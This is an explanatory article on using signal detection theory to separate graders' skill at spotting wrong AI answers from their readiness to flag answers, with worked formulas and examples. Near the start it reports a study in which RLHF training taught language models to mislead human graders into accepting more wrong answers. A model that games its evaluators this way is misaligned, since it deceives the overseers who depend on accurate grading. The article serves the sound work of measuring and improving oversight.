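# Discrimination and Acceptance Threshold in Expert Detection of AI Errors

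## The difference between telling errors apart and flagging more answers

Companies that train language models pay people, called graders, to judge whether the models' answers are right or wrong. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers train a second model to imitate such judgements, then adjust the language model until its answers score well with the second model. The language model can therefore learn the graders' mistakes.

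Suppose a training team gives the same answers to lay graders and subject experts. The lay graders catch 60 of every 100 wrong answers, and the experts, who charge much more, catch 80. Are the experts better at telling wrong answers from right ones, or do they just flag more answers?

The experts may catch more errors because they are better at telling wrong answers from right ones, or because they reject more answers of every kind, including right ones. A team that looks only at the wrong answers cannot tell which explanation is correct. Signal detection theory, a mathematical account of how people decide on uncertain evidence, provides separate measures of the ability to tell answers apart and the tendency to reject them.

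Wixted (2026), in *Signal Detection Theory*, gives an extreme case from memory research. A person studies 25 faces, sees the same 25 again, and claims to recognise every one. The score of 100% could come from someone with a perfect memory or from someone with no memory at all who says yes to everything. To find out which, the experimenter has to mix in faces the person has never seen. A team comparing graders needs to include right answers for the same reason. Until the team counts how many of those the experts rejected, it can't tell whether the figure of 80 in 100 reflects an ability to recognise errors or a tendency to flag more answers.

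### The four outcomes of a verdict

To score a grader, a study needs a gold label for each answer, which is the verdict it treats as true. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested how well people could check a model's work before and after the model was trained with RLHF, and it took gold labels from two sources. For questions about long reading passages, three to five people working without a time limit had settled the correct choice. For programming problems, a program counted as right if it passed all of its automatic tests, which averaged 34 per problem. The study's graders had three minutes for a reading question and ten for a program. Untimed expert judgement, as Wen and colleagues point out, costs too much for large-scale training, so the verdicts that a model learns from usually come from people who are hurried, less expert, or both.

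Some gold labels also involve a choice. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) applies signal detection theory to people who supervise AI systems, with the aim of covering unfair outputs as well as inaccurate ones. Someone has to choose a standard of fairness before anyone can count the unfair outputs a supervisor missed.

A grader either flags an answer as wrong or accepts it as right, and the answer is either wrong or right according to the gold labels, so there are four possible outcomes.

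| | Grader flags the answer | Grader accepts the answer |
|---|---|---|
| **Answer is wrong** | Catch (a "hit"); rate H | False acceptance (a "miss"); rate 1 − H |
| **Answer is right** | False flag (a "false alarm"); rate F | Correct acceptance (a "correct rejection"); rate 1 − F |

The catch rate H is the share of wrong answers that the grader flags, and the false-flag rate F is the share of right answers that the grader flags. In signal detection theory, these are called the hit rate and the false-alarm rate. The two rates also determine how often the grader accepts wrong and right answers, because every answer is either flagged or accepted. For example, a grader who flags 60% of the wrong answers accepts the other 40%.

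The traditional names depend on which kind of answer counts as the "signal", the thing to detect. A grader looking for mistakes would naturally treat wrong answers as the signal, as Langer and colleagues do. This matches older practice in factories and hospitals, where the signal is the faulty item or the diseased patient. A hit is then an error caught, and a false alarm is a good answer rejected.

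AI papers often count in the other direction. Wen and colleagues, for example, use "false positive rate" to mean how often people judged a wrong output correct, which is false acceptance, 1 − H. On the reading questions, this rate rose from 41.0% to 65.1% after one version of RLHF, so the catch rate fell from 59.0% to 34.9%. A reader who took "false positive" to mean "false alarm" would wrongly conclude that the graders were rejecting more good answers, rather than accepting more bad ones.

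### Evidence, overlap and a threshold

Radar researchers developed signal detection theory in the early 1950s, according to Anderson's *Teaching signal detection theory with pseudoscience* (2015). At the University of Michigan, Wesley Peterson and Ted Birdsall worked out the mathematics of an ideal detector, and Wilson "Spike" Tanner applied it to psychophysics, the study of how sensations depend on physical stimuli (Acoustics Today, 2021). His colleagues David Green and John Swets built it into a general theory of detection, and their 1966 book *Signal Detection Theory and Psychophysics* introduced it to psychologists more widely.

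The model assumes that every answer gives the grader some amount of evidence that the answer is wrong. In a medical answer, this evidence might be a dose that looks high or a drug that does not fit the complaint. The model treats all of it as one quantity, ranging from "nothing looks wrong" to "this is plainly wrong".

Wrong answers produce more of this evidence than right answers on average, but the amount varies a lot. Some wrong answers are written well enough to raise little suspicion, and some right answers look suspicious because they use an unfamiliar method or are clumsily worded. The same answer may also seem more suspicious to a grader on one occasion than on another, because attention drifts. A plot of the evidence therefore has two overlapping humps, with the one for wrong answers further along the scale than the one for right answers.

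The grader then needs a threshold, a level of evidence above which to flag an answer and below which to accept it. Because the humps overlap, any threshold near the middle of the scale lets some wrong answers through and flags some right ones. H is the portion of the wrong-answer hump above the threshold, and F is the portion of the right-answer hump above it. The theory does not fix where the threshold must go. The grader sets it, though instructions and incentives can shift it, as Wixted notes.

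On this account, a grader flags a correct answer because it looked wrong on that reading, so a grader's mistakes need not be guesses.

The catch rate can rise in two ways. If the grader lowers the threshold, more wrong answers and more right answers clear it, so H and F rise together. If instead the humps move apart, because the grader knows more and errors stand out better, H can rise while F stays the same or falls. Stanislaw and Todorov (1999), in *Calculation of signal detection theory measures*, state that reducing the overlap is the only way to raise the hit rate while reducing false alarms.

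Researchers usually can't observe the evidence a grader weighs, but the study of RLHF makes a threshold partly visible. Wen and colleagues asked each grader how confident they were that the answer was correct, in five steps from 0% to 100%, and counted anything above 50% as acceptance. A grader who was torn and chose 50% therefore counted as flagging the answer. If the researchers had also counted 50% as acceptance, all of these verdicts would have changed from flags to acceptances, and both H and F would have been lower, even though no grader had changed their opinion of any answer.

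### The two measures

Discrimination, written d′ and read "d prime", is the distance between the centres of the two humps, in standard deviations. Researchers cannot observe it directly, but they can calculate it from H and F if each hump is a normal (bell-shaped) curve and the two curves have the same spread. These two assumptions define the equal-variance model, the simplest version of the theory. Stanislaw and Todorov consider equal spread the more doubtful assumption, and a single pair of values for H and F is not enough to test it.

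The calculation uses the function z, which converts a share into a position on the normal curve. Half of the area under the curve lies below its centre, so z(0.50) = 0. Eighty per cent lies below a point 0.84 standard deviations above the centre, so z(0.80) = 0.84, and by symmetry z(0.20) = −0.84. Any spreadsheet can do the conversion.

Now put the centre of the right-answer curve at zero and call the threshold t. A share F of the right answers lies above t, which means that t = −z(F). The centre of the wrong-answer curve sits at d′, and a share H of the wrong answers lies above t, which means that this centre is z(H) above the threshold: d′ − t = z(H). Substituting for t gives

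d′ = z(H) − z(F).

A d′ of zero means the grader cannot tell wrong answers from right ones at all, and larger values mean it separates them better.

The measure of the threshold, c, gives its distance from the midpoint between the two centres. The curves cross at that point, and a grader who puts the threshold there leans neither towards flagging nor towards accepting. The midpoint is at d′/2, so c = t − d′/2, which works out as

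c = −½[z(H) + z(F)].

A grader with a positive c wants more evidence before flagging an answer, while one with a negative c flags readily. A sceptical grader, meaning one who readily flags right and wrong answers alike, has a low c.

Other authors call d′ "sensitivity" and c the "criterion" or "response bias". Stanislaw and Todorov warn that some authors leave out the minus sign in the formula for c, which reverses its meaning. Treating right answers as the signal also reverses the sign of c. The hit rate is then 1 − F and the false-alarm rate is 1 − H. Since z(1 − p) = −z(p), d′ is −z(F) + z(H), as before, but c becomes +½[z(H) + z(F)], which has the opposite sign. The grader who is quick to flag, with a c of −0.29 when errors are the signal, has a c of +0.29 when right answers are the signal.

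### Three graders

In a hypothetical example, three graders review the same 100 wrong answers and 100 right answers. The lay grader flags 60 of the wrong answers and 20 of the right ones, so d′ = z(0.60) − z(0.20) = 0.25 + 0.84 = 1.09 and c = (0.84 − 0.25)/2 = +0.29. The other two are experts, and each flags 80 of the wrong answers.

| Grader | Wrong answers flagged (of 100) | Right answers flagged (of 100) | d′ | c |
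|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lay grader | 60 | 20 | 1.09 | +0.29 |
| Sceptical expert | 80 | 40 | 1.09 | −0.29 |
| Discriminating expert | 80 | 20 | 1.68 | 0 |

The sceptical expert has the same d′ as the lay grader and differs only in threshold, which is 0.59 standard deviations lower. This expert catches 20 more errors than the lay grader but also rejects 20 more right answers. The discriminating expert catches the same 20 extra errors without rejecting any more right answers than the lay grader does, so only the discriminating expert is more skilled at the task.

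If the model holds, the team could have had the sceptical expert's results by telling the lay graders to flag whenever they were in doubt. Lay graders who lowered their threshold by the right amount would also flag 80 wrong answers and 40 right ones, though real graders may not be able to follow such an instruction that precisely. No instruction of this kind would turn the lay grader into the discriminating expert, because at a d′ of 1.09 a grader who flags only 20 right answers catches only 60 wrong ones. Plotting H against F for every possible threshold gives the grader's ROC curve, and the lay grader and the sceptical expert are two points on the same curve.

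Accuracy, the share of verdicts that are correct, is not generally a reliable measure of discrimination, because it also depends on the threshold. It works here because the thresholds of the lay grader and the sceptical expert lie at equal distances on either side of the midpoint. Both get 140 of the 200 right, or 70%, while the discriminating expert gets 80%. Wixted describes two people who take a memory test with equal numbers of old and new faces. One has a hit rate of 0.84 and a false-alarm rate of 0.16, and the other has 0.98 and 0.50. Their accuracy is 84% and 74%, but the formula gives both a d′ of about 2, so they remember about equally well. The second person's accuracy is lower because they say "old" more readily.

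### When both measures differ

Real experts may not fit either type. An expert who flags 80 of the wrong answers and 30 of the right ones has a d′ of 1.37 and a c of −0.16, which makes this expert both more discriminating than the lay grader and more willing to flag answers. Stanislaw and Todorov say that any difference in hit rates may come from sensitivity, response bias, or both.

Even the discriminating expert differs from the lay grader on both measures, since c is 0 for the expert and +0.29 for the lay grader. Yet the two reject the same number of right answers, because both thresholds are 0.84 standard deviations above the centre of the right-answer curve. Their c values differ because c is measured from the midpoint between the two curves. When the wrong-answer curve moves further away, the midpoint moves too, so an unchanged threshold ends up closer to it. An expert with a d′ of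 1.68 who kept the lay grader's c of +0.29 would catch about 71 errors and reject about 13 right answers. The discriminating expert catches more errors than that but also rejects more right answers. It is therefore correct to say that "the threshold did not change" if this means that F stayed the same, but not if it means that c did.

A team that wants reviewers to catch more errors needs to know whether they fail to recognize errors or are reluctant to flag them, because the remedies differ. Quality-control inspectors in factories often catch fewer faulty items as a shift wears on, and Stanislaw and Todorov report that the usual cause is a change in response bias. Remedies aimed at the bias have followed, but they would fail if the inspectors had lost sensitivity. Similarly, new instructions can change how readily reviewers flag answers, but will not teach them the chemistry they need to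 recognize errors.

The same distinction applies when the grader is a language model. *LLMs as Signal Detectors* (2026) measures how well a model's confidence separates its correct answers from its incorrect ones and, separately, where its criterion lies. In one test, changing the temperature, which controls how randomly a model chooses its words, changed both sensitivity and the criterion. In experiments on people, by contrast, changing the payoffs shifts the criterion without changing sensitivity. The proposed explanation is that a different temperature also produces different answers, so the model was no longer judging the same material.

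## How discrimination and threshold are estimated from grading data

A grader's catch rate and false-flag rate give one point on an ROC curve. Under the equal-variance model, that point determines both discrimination (d′) and threshold (c). Without that assumption, many ROC curves pass through the point, so the two rates alone can't be used to identify the grader's curve.

Some comparisons don't need the curve. The discriminating expert in the earlier example did better than the lay grader whatever the shape of the two humps, because the expert caught more errors and rejected no more right answers. The sceptical expert caught as many errors as the discriminating expert but rejected twice as many right answers. Saying that the sceptical expert has the lay grader's skill and a lower threshold assumes that the curve for normal humps of equal spread joins their two points. Testing that assumption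 requires more points.

### Confidence ratings and the ROC curve

A study could get more points by having graders repeat the task under stricter and looser instructions. Confidence ratings take less work, because a single reading of each answer yields several points. Suppose the lay grader picks one of five ratings instead of giving a plain verdict.

| Rating | Wrong answers (of 100) | Right answers (of 100) | H, counting this rating and those above it as flags | F, counted the same way | d′ from that point |
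|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Certainly wrong | 39 | 5 | 0.39 | 0.05 | 1.37 |
| Probably wrong | 21 | 15 | 0.60 | 0.20 | 1.09 |
| Unsure | 14 | 20 | 0.74 | 0.40 | 0.90 |
| Probably right | 14 | 30 | 0.88 | 0.70 | 0.65 |
| Certainly right | 12 | 30 | 1 | 1 | none |

The analyst first counts only "certainly wrong" as a flag, then adds "probably wrong", and so on down the scale. Each step gives the rates the grader would have produced with a lower threshold. Five rating levels yield four useful points, because the last step flags everything and makes both rates 1 for any grader.

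The area under the curve through these points, the AUC, measures discrimination without reference to any one threshold. It is the probability that the grader would pick out the wrong answer when shown one wrong and one right answer, each drawn at random. It is 0.5 for a grader who cannot tell right answers from wrong ones and 1 for a perfect grader. Joining the points in the table with straight lines gives an area of 0.74. Stanislaw and Todorov warn that straight lines generally underestimate the area, because the true curve bulges above them. A smooth curve fitted by assuming normal distributions gives 0.75.

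Graders do not need an acceptance threshold to choose between two answers. Researchers who want to measure only discrimination can therefore show graders pairs of answers, but they will not learn how readily the graders flag errors.

### When the two humps differ in spread

In the last column of the table, d′ falls from 1.37 to 0.65, although all four values come from the same grader and the same opinions. Under the equal-variance model, the values would be equal apart from sampling error. They differ because the wrong answers in this example vary more than the right ones. Some contain obvious mistakes, while others look almost like right answers.

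To see why spread matters, give the right-answer hump a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and the wrong-answer hump a mean of μ and a standard deviation of σ. With the threshold at t, z(F) = −t and z(H) = (μ − t)/σ. Eliminating t gives

z(H) = μ/σ + (1/σ)·z(F).

The ROC curve is therefore a straight line when plotted in z units. Its slope s is 1/σ, the spread of the right answers divided by the spread of the wrong ones. The gap z(H) − z(F) is constant along the line only when s = 1. The points in the table have a slope of about 0.67, so the wrong answers are about one and a half times as spread out as the right ones. Stanislaw and Todorov advise testing whether the logarithm of the slope differs from 0, which is statistically better than testing whether the slope differs from 1.

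When the spreads differ, d_a takes the place of d′. It is the distance between the two means divided by the root mean square of the two standard deviations:

d_a = √(2/(1 + s²)) · [z(H) − s·z(F)].

If s = 1, d_a equals d′. With s = 0.67, every point in the table gives a d_a of 0.96 or 0.97. The area under the curve is AUC = Φ(d_a/√2), where Φ, the inverse of z, converts a position on the normal curve back into a share.

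Whether the sceptical expert is more skilled than the lay grader depends on the slope. At s = 1, both have a d′ of 1.09. If both have a slope of 0.67, the lay grader's d_a is 0.96 and the sceptical expert's is 1.19, so the expert is more skilled. If both have a slope of 1.5, the lay grader's d_a is 1.19 and the sceptical expert's is 0.96, so the expert is less skilled. The discriminating expert's d_a is 1.65 at either slope, higher than the lay grader's. The slope cannot be estimated from yes/no verdicts alone, but researchers who have only those can recalculate d_a for a range of plausible slopes and report whether their conclusion still holds.

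It is hard to guess in advance which hump is wider. *LLMs as Signal Detectors* fitted curves to three small language models' confidence in their own answers and found slopes below 1 in all 42 conditions. On trivia questions at a temperature of 1.0, the slopes were 0.57, 0.63 and 0.78, against about 0.80 in typical studies of human recognition memory. That study treated correct answers as the signal. Treating errors as the signal inverts the slope, so 0.57 becomes 1.75. A slope above 1 then means that the evidence varies more for correct answers than for errors, the reverse of the table above. These results may not hold when people grade answers that someone else wrote.

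Memory researchers have met the same difficulty. Levi, Rotello and Goshen-Gottstein, in *Empirical Recognition Memory Data Reveal Type-I Error Rates of Different Sensitivity Measures*, report that in simulations all the commonly used measures of sensitivity were confounded with bias, and only their own version of d_a was not. Some researchers use A′, which estimates the area under the ROC curve from one pair of rates without using normal distributions in its formula. But A′ also relies on an assumption about the rest of the curve, because it uses only one point, and Stanislaw and Todorov describe its use as controversial.

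### How precise the estimates are

Even with the right model, a grader who reads 100 answers of each kind gives only an estimate of d′. Its approximate standard error is

SE(d′) = √[ H(1 − H)/(N_wrong·φ(z_H)²) + F(1 − F)/(N_right·φ(z_F)²) ],

where N_wrong and N_right are the numbers of wrong and right answers, z_H and z_F are short for z(H) and z(F), and φ is the height of the normal curve at that point. H(1 − H)/N_wrong is the usual sampling variance of a proportion. Dividing by φ² converts it to z units, and because the curve is low in its tails, a small error in a rate near 0 or 1 becomes a large error in z.

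For the lay grader the two terms are 0.0161 and 0.0204, which gives a standard error of 0.19. For the discriminating expert each term is 0.0204 and the standard error is 0.20. The difference between them is 1.68 − 1.09 = 0.59, and its standard error is √(0.19² + 0.20²), or about 0.28. The 95% interval runs from roughly 0.04 to 1.13. So an expert who catches a third more errors than the lay grader, with no extra false flags, only just stands out from chance after 200 verdicts each. (If both read the same answers, their mistakes will tend to coincide, and the difference is then somewhat more precise than this calculation suggests.)

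Precision depends on the mix of right and wrong answers as well as their number. If only 20 of the 200 answers were wrong, the standard error of the difference would rise to 0.45. Almost all of the uncertainty would come from those 20 answers, so adding more right answers would barely reduce it.

A difference in threshold is easier to detect than a difference in discrimination. Since c is half the sum of the same two z values, with the sign reversed, its standard error is half that of d′. The lay grader and the sceptical expert differ in c by 0.59, which is more than four times the standard error of about 0.14. A study can therefore find a clear difference in threshold and no significant difference in discrimination even when the two differences are equally large, so a non-significant result for d′ does not show that two groups have the same skill.

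Miller (1996), in *The sampling distribution of d'*, compared the 1967 formula for the standard error of d′ with exact calculations. The formula was very accurate when a person judged more than 100 items of each kind and d′ was no higher than 1. At higher values of d′, it could understate the true variance by 10%, even in fairly large samples.

Miller also found that estimates of d′ from small samples are biased, by an amount that depends on the sample size. Each of 5,000 simulated experiments had 40 people with the same true d′ of 2.56, half of whom judged 20 items of each kind and half 80. A standard test found a significantly higher mean d′ in the group with fewer items in 8.8% of the experiments, compared with the 2.5% expected by chance. This bias can distort comparisons of experts with lay graders, because experts are expensive and a study may collect fewer answers from each of them.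 Small samples can also make estimates too low. With only eight items of each kind, a true d′ of 2.5 gave an average estimate of 2.39. Collecting the same number of answers from each grader in both groups removes this source of difference, at least when the groups' true scores are similar.

### Rates of 0 and 1

Some careful graders flag none of the right answers, and d′ then can't be calculated because z(0) is minus infinity. The usual remedy replaces a rate of 0 with 0.5/n and a rate of 1 with (n − 0.5)/n, where n is the number of answers of that kind. For an expert who flags 16 of 20 wrong answers and 0 of 20 right ones, this changes F from 0 to 0.025 and gives a d′ of 2.80. The log-linear correction instead adds 0.5 to the number of flags and 1 to the number of answers, for both right and wrong answers, and gives 2.77 for the same expert. Stanislaw and Todorov report that the log-linear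 method works reasonably well, and its advocates apply it to every grader, even when neither rate is 0 or 1.

The two results are close, but the half used in each method is a convention. Miller tried replacing it with 0.0001, which would give this expert a d′ of 5.26. If the expert had flagged a single right answer, no correction would have been needed and d′ would have been 2.49. Miller found that dropping graders with extreme rates also biases the average. The remedy is to have each grader judge more answers. By Miller's calculations, 50 to 100 of each kind are probably enough for a d′ below 3, while a d′ near 5 takes up to 1,000.

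### Many graders, many answers

Pooling all graders' verdicts makes extreme rates rarer but distorts d′ if graders have different thresholds. For example, two graders could each have a d′ of 2.05, with the first flagging 98% of wrong answers and 50% of right ones, and the second flagging 50% and 2%. Their pooled rates are 74% and 26%, which give a d′ of 1.29. If lay graders vary more in their thresholds than experts do, pooling alone will make the experts look more discriminating.

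A mixed-effects probit model uses the individual verdicts and avoids this. *Functions for traditional and multilevel approaches to signal detection theory* (2009) argues for multilevel models of this family and supplies a function for fitting them in R, a free statistics program. For grading data, let W be 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, and let G be 1 for an expert and 0 for a lay grader. The model is

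P(flag) = Φ(b₀ + b₁W + b₂G + b₃WG + grader effects + answer effect).

If we ignore the random effects, a lay grader flags a right answer with probability Φ(b₀), so b₀ is the lay z(F). A lay grader flags a wrong answer with probability Φ(b₀ + b₁), so b₁ = z(H) − z(F), which is the lay d′. The same subtraction for experts gives b₁ + b₃, so the group-by-correctness interaction, b₃, is the difference in discrimination (expert d′ minus lay d′).

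The coefficient b₂ is the difference in z(F). Compared with the lay grader, the discriminating expert has b₂ = 0 and b₃ = 0.59, and the sceptical expert has b₂ = 0.59 and b₃ = 0. If the analyst codes wrong answers as +½ and right answers as −½, the group coefficient equals the difference in c with its sign reversed.

The random effects give each grader their own threshold and d′, and allow some answers to be flagged more often than others of the same kind. Without them, an analysis of 10 graders and 200 answers would treat the 2,000 verdicts as independent. Its standard errors would then be too small, because when one grader misses a wrong answer, the others often miss it too. A study of three experts supports only limited conclusions about experts in general, however many answers they read.

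Adding random effects also changes the scale of the coefficients, which then measure distance relative to the noise left after the model accounts for differences between answers. If the answer effects have a variance of 0.5, a d′ of 1.09 from the simple formula is multiplied by √(1 + 0.5) to give about 1.34 on the model's scale. An analyst should convert one scale to the other before comparing a fitted coefficient with a d′ from another study.

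### Recovering the rates from published summaries

Many readers have only a published summary to work with. Three figures are enough to recover both rates: the share of answers that are correct (p), the share that graders accepted (A), and the share of verdicts that disagree with the gold label (E). Write r for the acceptance rate of right answers and w for the acceptance rate of wrong ones. Graders accept some of each, so

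A = p·r + (1 − p)·w.

A verdict is an error if it rejects a right answer or accepts a wrong one, so

E = p·(1 − r) + (1 − p)·w.

Subtracting the second equation from the first removes w and leaves A − E = 2pr − p. Adding them removes r from the sum and leaves A + E = p + 2(1 − p)w. Hence

r = (A − E + p)/(2p) and w = (A + E − p)/(2(1 − p)).

The false-flag rate F is then 1 − r, and the catch rate H is 1 − w. In the lay grader's case, half of the answers are correct, and the grader accepts 60% of all the answers and gets 30% of the verdicts wrong. The formulas give r = 0.80 and w = 0.40, which match the original counts.

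All three figures must describe the same verdicts. If a result is below 0 or above 1 by more than rounding can explain, that is a sign that they don't. Rounding makes the estimates less accurate when one kind of answer is rare. Suppose that 90% of the answers are correct, graders accept 76% of all answers, and 22% of the verdicts are wrong. The formula gives an H of 0.60, but if each percentage is rounded to the nearest whole number, H could be between about 0.55 and 0.66.

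Rates recovered in this way are averages over graders, so a d′ calculated from them has the same pooling problem. The summaries also give little information about sampling error. Reviewers who want to combine studies can partly address this with Botella and Suero's (2019) method, which estimates the variance of d′ from the mean and variance of the hit and false-alarm rates across participants and allows people to differ in both sensitivity and criterion. But a study that reports only A, E and p does not supply those variances.

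### What a difference in c can mean

Older studies often describe the threshold with β instead of c. β is the height of the wrong-answer hump at the threshold divided by the height of the right-answer hump there, so it measures how strongly the evidence must favour "wrong" before the grader flags an answer. A β of 2 means that evidence at the threshold is twice as likely to come from a wrong answer as from a right one. The two measures have a simple relation in the equal-variance model. Stanislaw and Todorov give ln β as ½[z(F)² − z(H)²], and factoring the difference of squares turns this into

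ln β = c·d′.

Graders with the same d′ fall in the same order on c and β, but graders who differ in d′ may not. Suppose a novice flags 50% of wrong answers and 16% of right ones, while an expert flags 83% and 6%. The novice has a c of 0.50 and a β of 1.6, and the expert has a c of 0.30 and a β of 2.1. The novice is more reluctant to flag as measured by c, but the expert is more reluctant as measured by β. The same disagreement occurs in a real comparison of fingerprint examiners and novices.

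Stanislaw and Todorov note that many authors now recommend c, partly because changes in d′ affect β but not c. c is therefore better for describing where the threshold lies relative to the midpoint, but less suitable for testing whether two groups apply the same standard of proof. Suppose two graders flag an answer only when its appearance is at least twice as likely if it is wrong as if it is right. Both have a β of 2, but if their d′ values are 1 and 2.5, their c values are 0.69 and 0.28. Anyone who claims that experts are more sceptical should at least report H and F, so that readers can calculate both indices.

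Neither index explains why the threshold is where it is. Witt, Taylor and colleagues, in *Signal detection measures cannot distinguish perceptual biases from response biases*, show this with the Müller-Lyer illusion, in which a line looks longer or shorter depending on which way the tails at its ends point. They simulated observers who judged lines of 5 cm and 7 cm as "short" or "long". The tails shifted the perceived length of both lines, but the observers always answered "long" if a line looked longer than 6 cm. The illusion changed c but not d′. When they instead kept perception fixed and changed the 6 cm cutoff, c and d′ were similar to those in the illusion simulation.

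c gives the position of the threshold relative to the humps, so moving both humps up by 0.59 has the same effect on H and F as moving the threshold down by 0.59. The sceptical expert may therefore not be unusually willing to flag answers. Perhaps every answer looks more suspicious to a specialist, who notices loose wording even in the right ones. If so, an instruction to "flag less" might bring this expert's verdicts into line with the lay grader's, but it would do so by compensating for how suspicious the answers look.

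When only the wrong-answer hump moves up, as in the earlier comparison of the lay grader with the discriminating expert, c measured from the midpoint falls by half the shift. Witt and colleagues add, in the version accepted for publication, that c reflects the decision rule alone if only one hump moves, but that is not true of c measured this way.

Research on language models faces the same ambiguity. In *Measuring the metacognition of AI*, Servajean and Servajean (2026) tell GPT-5 and two other models that one of two responses carries a high risk, and use the shift in c to assess whether the models become more cautious. But the warning is part of the text the model processes, so it could change how the material looks to the model as well as how much evidence the model requires. Separating these two effects requires evidence from outside signal detection theory. For human observers, Witt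 and colleagues suggest indirect measures, such as people's actions, and designs that leave less room for decision biases.

### Estimation without gold labels

Everything so far assumes that the gold labels are correct, but they often aren't. In *LLMs as Signal Detectors*, a human check of 1,200 automatic scores found a missed-match rate of 30.1%, where a missed match is a correct answer that the scoring program marked as incorrect. Other projects have no gold labels, only the verdicts of several graders.

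Latent-truth models treat the correct verdict on each answer as unknown and estimate it together with every grader's H and F. A. P. Dawid and A. M. Skene published the classic version in 1979. Their procedure can start from a majority vote. It calculates each grader's rates as if the vote were correct, uses those rates to estimate the probability that each answer is wrong, recalculates the rates with these probabilities as weights, and repeats the last two steps until the estimates stop changing.

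The middle step gives better graders more influence. Suppose half of all answers are wrong, and the discriminating expert flags an answer that two lay graders accept. The expert is four times as likely to flag a wrong answer as a right one (0.80 against 0.20). Each lay grader is half as likely to accept a wrong answer as a right one (0.40 against 0.80). The odds that the answer is wrong are therefore 4 × ½ × ½ = 1, which is an even chance, even though two of the three graders accepted it.

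Once the model has estimated each grader's H and F, the usual formulas give d′ and c. Lawrence DeCarlo's rater models estimate discrimination and thresholds directly, so they can also handle graded scores. Welinder and colleagues (2010) model each item as having several hidden features that graders can weigh differently, which suits cases where a chemist and a copy editor flag the same answer for unrelated reasons.

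Without gold labels, the basic model needs at least three graders. Three graders can produce eight patterns of verdicts, whose frequencies supply seven independent numbers. The model has seven unknowns: the error base rate, and an H and an F for each grader. Two graders supply three numbers for five unknowns, so their data can't determine them without further assumptions. The estimates also depend on assuming that graders are mostly better than chance, because swapping "right" and "wrong" throughout would fit the data equally well.

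The basic model also assumes that graders' errors are independent, given whether the answer is right or wrong. Fluent, plausible errors break this assumption because they fool many graders at once. Suppose the discriminating expert works with a large group of lay graders, and 20 of the 100 wrong answers are so convincing that all the lay graders accept them. The expert flags all 20. If the model treats the majority verdict as the truth, it counts those 20 answers as right and the expert's flags on them as mistakes. The expert then appears to catch 60 of 80 wrong answers and to flag 40 of 120 right ones. The estimate of d′ drops from 1.68 to 1.11 and c moves from 0 to −0.12, so the expert looks like a slightly sceptical lay grader despite knowing more than the lay graders do.

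Gold labels for even a sample of the answers can expose this problem. The sample has to include answers that every grader accepted, because checking only the disputed ones would not reveal errors that all the graders missed.

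## How grading studies confuse skill with scepticism

Grading studies that do not calculate d′ and c usually report another score, such as a catch rate, accuracy, an average rating or an agreement coefficient. A group can look more skilled on all of these merely by flagging more answers. The lay grader and the sceptical expert from the earlier example both have a d′ of 1.09, so a score that ranks the expert higher does not measure discrimination alone.

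### Only wrong answers, or only false acceptances

Some studies show graders only wrong answers. These studies measure only H, so the sceptical expert gets the same 80% as the discriminating one. Higham, Modirrousta-Galian and Seabrooke (2023), in *Mean rating difference scores are poor measures of discernment*, describe an example from misinformation research. People watched a video about a manipulative technique, such as the false dichotomy, then had to identify the technique in statements that used it. They did better than people who had not seen the video. But the test contained no statements free of manipulation, so the viewers might have started to see manipulation everywhere.

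Asking graders to locate the error helps a little to separate skill from scepticism. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) assembled five sets of correct and flawed solutions in *FindTheFlaws*, with notes on where the errors are. They observe that researchers studying AI supervision have focused far more on whether judges reach the right verdict than on whether they find the real problem. A grader who flags a solution out of general suspicion will often point to the wrong step. Even so, a grader who names a suspect step in every solution will sometimes be right, while a cautious grader gets no credit for suspicions they don't report, so the study still needs to include correct solutions.

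Other studies include right answers but report only the share of wrong ones that people accepted (1 − H), often called "over-reliance". On this measure, the sceptical expert's 20% looks twice as good as the lay grader's 40%. The remedy is to report the acceptance rate for right answers too, as *Beyond AI advice* (2026) does for AI recommendations. If a paper omits that rate, readers can often recover it with the formulas given earlier.

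The rate at which experts flag correct outputs can change how we interpret a low catch rate, which on its own suggests poor skill. *EduPanel* (2026) had experts check the output of an AI system that rates teaching videos, with planted errors mixed in among correct outputs. The experts caught only 44% of the errors, but they also flagged only 10% of the correct outputs. Under the equal-variance model, these rates give a d′ of about 1.13, close to that of the hypothetical lay grader, and a c of about +0.72. With the same d′ and a threshold at the midpoint, the experts would have caught about 71% of the errors and flagged 29% of the correct outputs. These figures are rough because the published rates pool all the experts, but they suggest that a high threshold accounts for much of the low catch rate.

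### Accuracy on an unbalanced set

Accuracy combines the two rates, but the mix depends on the error base rate, π, which is the share of wrong answers in the set:

accuracy = π·H + (1 − π)·(1 − F).

| Grader | 10% of answers wrong | 50% wrong | 90% wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lay grader | 78% | 70% | 62% |
| Sceptical expert | 62% | 70% | 78% |
| Discriminating expert | 80% | 80% | 80% |

Each grader behaves the same way in every column, yet the sceptical expert scores much lower than the lay grader when most answers are right and much higher when most are wrong. When 90% of the answers are wrong, the sceptical expert scores within two points of the discriminating one, and someone who flags every answer without reading it scores 90%, higher than all three graders. Skill can also make little difference to accuracy. When 10% of the answers are wrong, the discriminating expert scores only two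 points higher than the lay grader.

Sets with many wrong answers are common in research on error detection. One of the FindTheFlaws sets, Adversarial MedQA, has 319 medical exam questions with answers from a version of GPT-4. Recchia and colleagues chose the items so that 80% of the answers were wrong according to the exam's key. With that mix, the lay grader would score 64% and the sceptical expert 76%.

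An even split prevents this reversal, but accuracy still depends on the threshold, as the two people in Wixted's memory test showed. Studies should therefore report H and F and calculate d′ and c from them. *Generative AI Literacy Training Improves Intelligence Analysts' Discrimination* (2026) does this for a related problem. The training showed analysts 50 AI-generated images and only 7 real ones, so any gain in accuracy might have come from a habit of answering "AI". d′ rose by 0.36 (p = 0.003), while c moved by 0.12 towards "AI", which was not significant (p = 0.230). The analysts became more discriminating, but it is less certain whether their threshold also moved, because the p-value for c implies a standard error of about 0.10, so the true shift could have been 0.3.

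### Differences in mean ratings

Many studies ask for ratings instead of verdicts, for example how reliable a news item looks on a scale from 1 to 7. The researchers then subtract the average rating of false items from that of true items and call the result discernment. Lowering every rating by one point would leave this score unchanged, but Higham and colleagues show that a change in scepticism does not generally shift all ratings equally, so it can alter the score.

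A person who uses a seven-point scale needs six cut-offs, called response criteria, to turn an impression into a number. These criteria can change while the impressions stay the same. Higham learned this as a lecturer when he moved from Canada, where essays averaged about 70%, to the UK, where about 62% is typical. He had to re-mark his first batch, although he hadn't changed his mind about which essays were good and which were poor.

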